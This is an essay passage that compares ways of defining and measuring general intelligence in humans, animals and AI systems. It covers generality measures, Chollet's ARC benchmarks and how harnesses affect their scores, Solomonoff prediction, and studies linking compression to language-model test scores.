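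Suppose two pupils take a test with equal numbers of arithmetic and geography questions at every difficulty from 0 to 10. Ann answers every question up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Her capability is 5 and $M$ is 12.5, so her spread is $\sqrt{25 - 25} = 0$ and her generality is infinite. Ben answers all the arithmetic questions and none of the geography questions, so he answers half the questions at every difficulty. His capability is also 5, but $M$ is 25, so his spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$ and his generality is 0.2. Ben's lower generality reflects his specialisation, even though the calculation doesn't use any information about which questions belong to which subject.

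Hernández-Orallo and colleagues convert generality to a range from −1 to +1 so they can compare tests with different scales. Ann scores +1 and Ben scores 0, as would anyone whose success doesn't depend on difficulty. A pupil who solved only the hardest half of the questions would score −1.

They applied the measure to people, animals and machines:

- **Mazes.** 496 people looked for the route that collected the most dots in each of 23 mazes. Their average generality was 0.31, and about 13 per cent scored below zero, which means that they failed more often on the easier mazes. More capable people were neither more nor less general.
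- **Letter series.** 48 people and 12 programs filled in missing letters. The people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of that kind and failed on simple series of other kinds.
- **Pictures.** People were the most capable and the most general at recognising distorted objects, ahead of macaques and six neural networks that other researchers had tested by 2018. People and macaques were reliably good with the least distorted pictures, and none of the networks were.
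- **Smells.** Ten rats had to tell a new odour from one they had met before, with up to 72 odours to remember. Most had a generality near zero, so the number of odours was a poor guide to whether a rat would succeed.
- **Learning from rewards.** In an older set of 140 experiments, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. The evidence is weaker than it appears because each test covers only one kind of task. Performing evenly across mazes doesn't show that someone can also nurse patients, and a machine that solved every maze up to some difficulty would score +1 even if it could do nothing else. Results from 2021 also provide little evidence about current AI systems.

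The measure also depends heavily on the scale of difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, changing the scale changed which program was the most general. So the rats' low scores might mean that their memory is erratic, or only that something other than the number of odours makes the task hard for a rat.

Whether humans count as general could depend entirely on how difficulty is measured. If a task's difficulty is the amount of computation it needs, multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is easy and crossing a crowded room is hard. Most people can't do the multiplication in their heads but can cross the room without thinking, so they would look a lot like the pupil who solves only the hardest questions. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with what people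 find easiest, such as walking, and do well at things people find difficult, such as chess. But if a task is difficult when most people fail at it, humans are fairly general almost by definition.

The mix of questions at each level also reintroduces weights. If nine out of ten questions were arithmetic, Ben's capability would rise to 9 and his generality to 0.33, even though he had learned nothing new.

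### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and recommend that people stop evaluating AI systems for intelligence and evaluate them only for generality. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should be good at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They keep only the first. A system's generality is then its expected performance

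$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the score of system $M$ on task $t$, and $Q$ gives the probability of each task.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first tries to build a robot that plays all three well. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a single underlying "athletic intelligence" and doesn't find one that fits all three sports. They conclude that an engineer can pursue generality without a fixed set of tasks. But the first engineer also has a fixed set, the three sports, and might build a robot that can't swim. They say that evaluators need only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, which they can update as new tasks emerge. Evaluators would still have to decide what the sample should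 represent, and that decision fixes $Q$.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, since one system may fail at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. They therefore add the 2021 measure of generality, but they write the spread differently, as

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves. The change has odd results for the pupils:

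| Pupil | Capability | Generality by the formula of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Generality by the formula of Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | infinite | 0.31 |
| Ben: half the questions at every difficulty | 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Cal: only questions above difficulty 5 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Dee: everything up to difficulty 10 | 10 | infinite | 0.11 |

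The second formula gives Cal, who fails every easy question, exactly the same generality score as Ann. Dee can answer everything Ann can and much more, but she gets the lowest score of the four. The formula measures how narrow a band of difficulty someone's successes occupy, which isn't what Dhar and colleagues say they want. Their case for abandoning talk of intelligence doesn't depend on this formula, but anyone who wants to use the measure should use the 2021 version.

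### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) openly uses human abilities as its standard. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from psychologists' research on human test results, and each of ten broad areas, such as reasoning or visual processing, counts for a tenth of the total score.

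Equal weights are less impartial than they look, because an ability's share of the marks depends on how abilities are divided into areas. The list has separate entries for storing long-term memories and for retrieving them, so long-term memory gets a fifth of the marks. If psychologists had treated it as one area, it would count for about half as much.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that this definition is too narrow, and that it is inconsistent because human cognition isn't general. A more obvious problem with it as an account of general intelligence is that most people who have ever lived were not well-educated adults. A clever ten-year-old wouldn't meet the definition, nor would a hunter-gatherer with the same kind of brain as Hassabis. Block's Martians wouldn't meet it either if they reasoned brilliantly about everything except the things on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer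 that they are setting a target for AI, not defining intelligence in general. A human standard is useful for that purpose because people already know roughly what an educated adult can do and have tests for it.

### Three ranges of problems

LeCun and Hassabis could agree on everything people can and can't do and still disagree about whether people are general, because they could have different ranges of problems in mind. If the range is every possible problem, no finite system is general.

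A second range is the problems that arise in our world. It excludes patternless functions and includes judging where a thrown ball will land, so people do much better on it. But this range depends on goals, because a problem arises only for something that has one. Rain on a hillside is a problem only if somebody wants to stay dry. The world determines which regularities can be exploited, but it doesn't determine which uses of them should count. If every creature's problems counted equally, most of the problems on Earth would belong to bacteria, and finding sugar would count for more than all of physics.

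A third range is the problems that humans care about. MIRI's weighting by what is "relevant to our concerns" belongs here, as presumably does the "utility" in superhuman adaptable intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues call it circular to define generality in human terms and then use humans as the model of it. That objection holds if the range is what humans *can do*, since humans could hardly fail, but not if it is what they care about. People care about protein structures, next month's weather and cures for cancer, and for most of history they made little progress on any of them. Humans are fairly general over this range, but they have plenty of room to improve, and a machine could be more general than they are.

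A definition based on human concerns can still be objective. Whether a mushroom is edible for humans depends on human digestion, but biologists can still find out. However, "edible for humans" is a poor scale for comparing the diets of cows and termites. A scale of intelligence based on human concerns would be just as poor for comparing minds that want very different things, which is what a definition without goals was meant to do.

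## The ARC tests: intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet accepts a human scale for intelligence, but he uses it to measure how efficiently a system learns, not how much it can do. He does this because programmers can make a system as good as they like at one task, by building in knowledge of it or by training on unlimited data, without making the system better at anything else (Chollet 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence*). When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have learned it with abilities that would also work elsewhere. We can't infer this about a chess program whose makers supplied the knowledge. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns priors and experience into new skills at valuable tasks that require it to adapt. *Priors* are what the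 system knows before it meets a task, and *experience* is what it then learns from the task.

### Two programs learn a card game

Chollet's full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might receive. Without that step, it is

$$I = \text{Avg}_{\,T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \cdot \frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T} \right]$$

The *scope* is the set of tasks that count. $\theta_T$ is the skill level the system has to reach on task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value someone places on reaching it. The other three quantities are measured relative to the shortest program that reaches that level. $P_T$, the priors, is the share of this program that the system contains at the start. $E_T$, the experience, adds up the relevant new information the system receives at each step of training. $GD_T$, the *generalization difficulty*, is the share of the program that would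 still be missing given both the system's initial state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the test point right.

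Suppose two programs learn a card game and end up equally good at it, and the shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. One program, the novice, starts with 200 of those bits and gets the remaining 800 from practice. The other, the insider, starts with 800 bits built in by its programmers and gets 200 from practice. Combining what each program knew at the start with the shortest strategy that would have won every practice game still leaves 400 of the 1,000 bits missing for the novice and 100 for the insider.

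| | Novice | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Score, if value times skill is 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The insider scores lower because its head start leaves it little to generalize. Priors and experience add up to 1 for both programs, since a program that works out a 1,000-bit solution without lucky guesses must get those 1,000 bits from its priors and experience combined. So learning from "little" information can only mean wasting little of it. A third program that started with the novice's priors but needed every lesson twice would have an experience of 1.6 and score about 0.22.

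A system that contains the whole solution from the start scores zero. This rules out Block's giant table, but a being that could do everything from birth would also score zero, which is far from the everyday concept of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our sprawling notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is a manifestation of it. Chollet could agree, because he doesn't claim to have found the "one true" definition and wants one that is useful for research.

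The formula doesn't include computing time. A program that tests a trillion rules against three examples has had no more experience than one that finds the right rule on its first try. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as factors that others might add, and says he left them out because efficiency with information seemed the most useful goal for AI researchers.

The score also depends on the scope. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all minds. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to the rest. Even a small change to a task can greatly affect performance. People quickly find nearly the shortest tour of a few cities, but when researchers asked them for the longest tour, they did worse than a simple rule based on going to the farthest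 city.

Chollet's definition therefore averages over goals, with weights that somebody has to choose. It also isn't goal-neutral, because he assumes that the system is trying to become skilled at each task. He says that he does not attempt to model why it should.

### Coloured grids

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed. Chollet instead designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to hold priors and experience constant, so that differences in score reflect differences in intelligence. Each task limits experience by showing only about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every cell correct. To control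 for priors, the tasks leave out words and arrows and use only what developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, a sense of small numbers, and basic geometry.

The 2019 test is now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules take more steps to work out. People need about 30 seconds for a task on the first test and 300 seconds on the second, according to the foundation's paper on its third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

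Programs made slow progress at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. A measure of information alone doesn't penalize this kind of brute force. The best contest score in 2024 was 53.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5 per cent in July 2026.

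Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, and their best score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* credits the new record to the researcher Yi-Chia Chen.

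The foundation doubts that all of this was learning on the spot. A developer can have a model invent ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The test tasks are then new to the model but similar to ones it has trained on. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much the data helped.

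### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and must work out by trial and error what the keys do and how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

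The score depends on the number of actions. If people typically complete a level in $h$ actions and the machine takes $a$, the machine gets

$$S = \min\left\{1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right\}$$

This is the version in *Memento 3* (2026), and it matches the foundation's verbal description (the formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well). A machine that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A machine that matches people on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/15$, or about 47 per cent. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the final result is the average over all games.

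Only moves in the game count as actions, so a machine can build a model of the game and rehearse a plan in it a thousand times without adding to its count. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the number of actions subsumes data, time, computation and risk, but this is hard to accept for computation. The number of actions is a much better measure of experience, since each action reveals something about the game, and in that respect the score is close to Chollet's $E_T$.

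The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed it. So every game is solvable, but a typical person wouldn't solve them all. The human figure $h$ is also a median of only the players who completed the level, while a machine that fails a level scores zero on it.

### Is finding the aim part of intelligence?

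The foundation counts "goal-setting" as one of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, and describes it as identifying desirable future states without instructions. But the prompt that every model receives includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." The model therefore starts with a goal, and has to discover which game states the designers have already decided count as winning. Agents in universal intelligence similarly have to work out what earns reward.

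Models often got this wrong at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs from spring 2026. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that it had to rotate pieces and then place them, but it aimed at the wrong target and began tracking a progress bar that didn't exist. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, because the two loosely resembled each other. Its knowledge of old video games made it worse at the new one. Chollet's formula doesn't account for this, because it counts priors only as a head start.

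Working out an aim in this sense seems to be part of intelligence on almost any definition. A new employee who works out what her department is trying to achieve, without being told, has understood something about the world. This ability is also useful whatever one's own goals are, because a saboteur needs it as much as a loyal colleague does.

The score doesn't isolate this ability, though. A model that worked out how to win but preferred to make pretty patterns would score zero, as a knowledge-seeking agent did on universal intelligence. Something similar happened with the human testers. The foundation paid $5 for each game completed, and a few people raced through the games, abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The foundation attributed this to a misunderstanding of the payments and excluded their sessions. That was reasonable because their results were poor evidence of their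 ability, but the results of a machine with unusual aims are not excluded in the same way.

ARC-AGI-3 can test whether a player discovers the goal its designers chose, but not whether the player can choose goals of its own, because a player who rejects the designers' goal fails the level.

### Where the measured system ends

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, no leading model scored above 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25. In April the foundation published revised figures based on a more lenient human baseline, and this change apparently moved Opus into first place, with 0.50 per cent to Gemini's 0.40.

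Scores have since risen enormously, but they depend on the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. With the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. These are the main results on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models:

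| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), a news report in *ARC Prize 2026* on results the foundation released on 4 December.

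The harness can matter more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar complaint about the testing of an earlier model. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent, compared with its official 7.8 per cent. That is nearly a fivefold increase, so the tripling in the title must refer to some other run.

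Chollet's definition implies that these scores belong to different systems. He defines an intelligent system as including its current state and the rule by which experience changes that state, so erasing the model's reasoning after every move changes the system. Similarly, a detective might work with an ordinary memory, or she might forget everything each evening except what is in her notebook. Both sets of results would be real, and which one measures "the detective" depends on whether her memory counts as part of her.

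The foundation considers both questions legitimate and now reports both scores. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. Chollet instead judges a setup by whether it relies on knowledge of the test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings "available to all API users", meaning anyone who connects their own software to the model.

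This line follows from his formula. Knowledge of the test adds to a system's priors and leaves less to generalize. Memory does neither, and it saves the system from having to learn the same thing twice. The foundation demonstrated the effect of knowing the test when it released a harness that replays human moves and scores 100 per cent on the public games. A less obvious case is a harness that researchers at Duke University designed around three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. Most of the skill on the first game presumably came from the researchers.

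Tools are harder to classify. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs for fighting and predicting patrols. Nobody had given it these programs, so writing them looks like learning. But the human testers had no computer or even scratch paper, and the foundation treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

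### Fewer moves, unknown priors

Machines now outperform people on ARC-AGI-3's own measure of learning efficiency. With the adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize admits it had expected that even a machine that completed a game would need much more exploration than a person. Instead, once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

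This is good evidence that Astra learns these games quickly, because the games were private and the foundation designed them to differ from the public ones. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in Chollet's sense, which also depends on priors, because a model trained on a large part of the internet starts a game with different knowledge from a human tester. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. By that rule, a large language model's score doesn't measure its intelligence, whether the score is high or low.

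Chollet's formula hardly penalizes knowledge that is irrelevant to the games. One could argue that most of a model's vast knowledge is irrelevant, but nobody can measure how much is relevant. It is also unclear when to start counting experience. A model's training counts as experience if the system began as a blank network, but as part of its priors if the system began on the day of its release. Human testers have histories too, including childhood and, for many, years of video games.

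The Decoder's article on Opus 5 gives a reason to take priors seriously. Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says these results are consistent with training on games of the same genre, although his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the model's gains to stronger reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

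Researchers also disagree about which ability limits systems' performance. The foundation designed the games to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception, not planning. If so, a low score may show that a program perceives the grid poorly, regardless of how well it can learn.

### What a game costs

The score does not count thinking, so ARC Prize reports the cost of thinking separately. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost and calls the relationship a key measure of efficiency. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost some 27 times as much. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to power a person's brain for one game would cost 0.067 cents, and Astra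 cost about half a million times that. A tester's fee pays mostly for her time and willingness to come, but Astra's price also has to cover more than electricity. The choice of comparison changes the ratio by a factor of nearly 20,000.

More reasoning sometimes cost less. On the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 to run with no reasoning effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, while its score rose from 35.2 to 62.7 per cent. Presumably a model that understands a game needs fewer moves, and each move costs money.

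Score and cost are better kept separate, because points per dollar can be a poor measure of intelligence. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program without neural networks that solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. According to ARC Prize, the 2025 contest winner solved 24 per cent of a private set for $0.20 per task. The cheaper program gets about 3,000 times as many points per dollar, which is impressive engineering, but few people would call it 3,000 times as intelligent.

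### After a perfect score

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition. It says it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and aims, unlike most of what people learn to do. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

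In Chollet's terms, this widens the scope, which his definition always left to whoever does the measuring, though sceptics may see it as moving the goalposts. A perfect score on one set of tasks predicts success on another only if the ability carries over, and Chollet recommended in 2019 that designers check this by comparing success on a benchmark with success on real tasks. A test of invention will also need a new scoring method, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves taken to reach an end point that its designers chose in advance.

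## Predictors and open-ended systems: intelligence with no goal of its own

Prediction is a promising basis for a goal-free definition of intelligence because a forecaster doesn't have to bring about any particular outcome, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to reach an end point that someone else chose. The same forecast of rain helps a farmer who wants rain and a bride who doesn't.

### Solomonoff's predictor

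Solomonoff induction, the most general of the predictors that Yudkowsky compared, goes back to Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). In its modern version, each computable source $\nu$ that might be generating the data has a starting weight $w_\nu$ of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and the probability of a sequence $x$ is the weighted average

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x)$$

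where $\nu(x)$ is the probability of $x$ if $\nu$ is the source. Each observation shifts weight towards the sources that made it likely.

Suppose a coin always lands heads, and a simplified predictor considers only two sources. "Always heads" has a weight of 1/1,024, and "fair coin" has the rest.

| Heads so far | Current weight of "always heads" | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
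| 5 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

If the tossing goes on forever, the probabilities the predictor gives to tails add up to only about 5.2. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the general limit for a source that produces a fixed sequence. The probabilities given to wrong outcomes never total more than $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the true source's starting weight, and here that limit is 6.9.

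Solomonoff had few rigorous results in 1964. He published the first error bound for his predictor 14 years later, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The bound, which also covers random sources, limits the total squared difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones to roughly the complexity of the source. For a fair coin, the predictor's probabilities converge to one half, although it never learns to predict individual tosses.

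A different reference machine could make "always heads" a 1,000-bit hypothesis, which would raise the limit to 693. The predictor would still learn the pattern, because it sees the next toss whatever it forecasts. AIXI, by contrast, can keep a false belief for ever because it never takes the action that would test it.

### One forecast, many goals

The claim that good prediction serves any goal has a mathematical version. Suppose that someone uses the forecasts to make decisions, and that each decision costs between 0 and 1 depending on what happens. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the bound

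$$\left(\sqrt{L_\xi} - \sqrt{L_\mu}\right)^2 \le 2\ln(1/w)$$

where $L_\xi$ is the total expected loss from using Solomonoff's predictor and $L_\mu$ is the loss of someone who knows the true source. With a weight of 1/1,024, if the informed person loses 10,000 over a long series of decisions, the predictor's user loses at most about 10,760. This holds for every way of assigning the costs.

In the treatise's example, a test indicates that a patient has a 10 per cent chance of having cancer. Missing a cancer counts as a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient counts as a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is then 0.009 for treatment and 0.1 for doing nothing (the treatise misprints 0.1 as 0.01), so the doctor should treat. If treating a healthy patient counted as a loss of 0.5 instead, the forecast would be the same, but the expected loss for treatment would be 0.45 and the doctor should wait.

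Prediction can therefore be goal-neutral, and adding a table of losses turns a predictor into a solver on the goal-as-input reading. But the bound assumes that decisions don't affect what happens next, whereas a forecast that a bank will collapse can cause the collapse, and a surgeon's decision changes the patient's condition. For this reason, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* claims that Solomonoff's method solves problems "of inductive type", such as predicting sequences and classifying things. Hutter devised AIXI for a different type of problem, choosing a series of actions.

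### What makes a forecast good?

A predictor can do well or badly only by some scoring rule, and a scoring rule is a standard of success. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one forecaster gives the correct outcome a probability $p$ of 1 on 99 days and 0 on one day, while another gives it 0.8 on all 100 days. If the penalty is the squared error, the first loses 1 and the second loses 4. If it is $\log_2(1/p)$, the first loses infinitely many bits and the second loses about 32. The true probabilities are the best forecast under both rules, but the rules penalize mistakes differently.

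A defender could answer that accuracy is part of what a belief is for, so it isn't a goal in the way that winning at chess is. This distinction is fair, and it makes accuracy a less arbitrary standard than most, but a definition based on accuracy still refers to a standard of success.

Someone also has to choose what to predict. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors that only approximate the ideal, as any real one must. Suppose a predictor's total loss, averaged over environments with the weights used in training, is just 0.01 bits worse than the ideal predictor's. In an environment with a weight of about one in a million, its total squared error can still run into the thousands, while the ideal predictor's stays below 14. The proof constructs such a predictor by replacing a good predictor's forecasts with even guesses after one opening sequence, which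 is so rare that the change barely affects the average loss.

Li and Teng take this as a reason to add training data for tasks that are important but rare, but the mathematics doesn't determine which tasks are important. The loss also gives no extra weight to important details, so a bit saved by guessing whether an author will write "big" or "large" counts as much as a bit saved by knowing whether a drug works.

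Prediction also leaves out choosing what to investigate. A physicist who suspects that magnetism affects a metal's resistance puts a magnet next to it, whereas a pure predictor waits for the next reading. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber share Legg and Hutter's doubt that anyone could measure the intelligence of an agent with no goals, because they think only actions can be evaluated objectively. This is too strong, since anyone can score a written forecast, whether or not its source has goals.

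### Compression and test scores

A good predictor is also a good compressor. If a model gives a word probability $p$, a standard coding method stores that word in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Developers first train language models to minimize the number of bits, which lets researchers test whether models that compress better are also better at other tasks.

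In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 public text predictors that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematical papers, using at least about 100 million characters of each. They compared these results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area (negative because better compressors need fewer bits). A straight line predicted a model's average score to within about 3 percentage points.

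Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this principle is narrower than the universal one they claim. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. So the text has to match the tasks, and someone has to choose the tasks first. They also left three models out of the mathematics calculation because those models had probably seen benchmark questions in training.

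Later studies found that the relationship wasn't always linear. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and saw no clear correlation. They then gave each model a little extra training in formatting answers, and tested it on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. This time, the number of bits a model needed correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of its score. On such a curve, saving a given number of bits adds more points for a model that already compresses well.

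Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the training data largely determine how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on other texts and tasks, while the model's size and design matter much less. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, infer from this that models with the same training data and equal loss have equal capabilities, and they rely on that inference in their own work. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports the inference, because models of several sizes and training methods fall on a single curve relating loss to task scores. But on tasks too hard for its small models, the paper scores how well a model predicts the correct answer, not whether the model gives that answer, so part of the agreement is between two measures of prediction.

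Two studies from 2026 limit the result. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares ways of training a model with fewer adjustable numbers. Across 90 saved models, prediction error alone forecast performance on other tasks with a correlation of about 0.87, but the method with the lowest error often didn't perform best on those tasks. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) compares 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents in the same order but with different *tokenizers*, the components that cut text into pieces before the model reads it. The correlation between compression and test scores was only −0.30 for mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two coding tests, and +0.02 for grammar.

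These figures are low partly because the 85 versions were about equally able. Their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeated runs of the same version would, and a correlation is hard to detect in so narrow a range. Schaeffer and Koyejo also give a deeper reason. Some of the bits needed for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question go to giving any of the listed answers at all, and others go to picking the correct one. Accuracy depends only on the bits for picking the correct answer, but changing the tokenizer mostly changed the number of bits for giving a listed answer.

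Compression is therefore a good rough guide to test scores when models differ widely and the text suits the test. This is evidence that prediction and problem solving are correlated in language models, but it doesn't show that they are the same thing. The test scores also come from tasks that people chose.

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that understanding is a mental model of how things in a domain depend on each other. People with such a model can predict facts they would otherwise have to store, so compression is a by-product of understanding. But compression is also possible without understanding. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws, while a stenographer could have shortened the same records by writing them in shorthand, without learning anything about planets. Queloz and Beckmann add that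 people want understanding they can explain and teach. A system trained only to predict has no such need, and may predict very well by means that nobody can follow. Such a system could beat Kepler on a measure of prediction alone and, if it were small enough, on a measure of compactness such as intelligence density.

### A model that plays characters

A language model trained only to predict text can continue a chess commentary, a love letter or a villain's speech. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that it is a mistake to ask what such a model wants. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. On this view, a character may want to win at chess even though the model that produces it does not. Janus also proposed a version of the orthogonality thesis for predictors, under which a model can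 simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of its own power.

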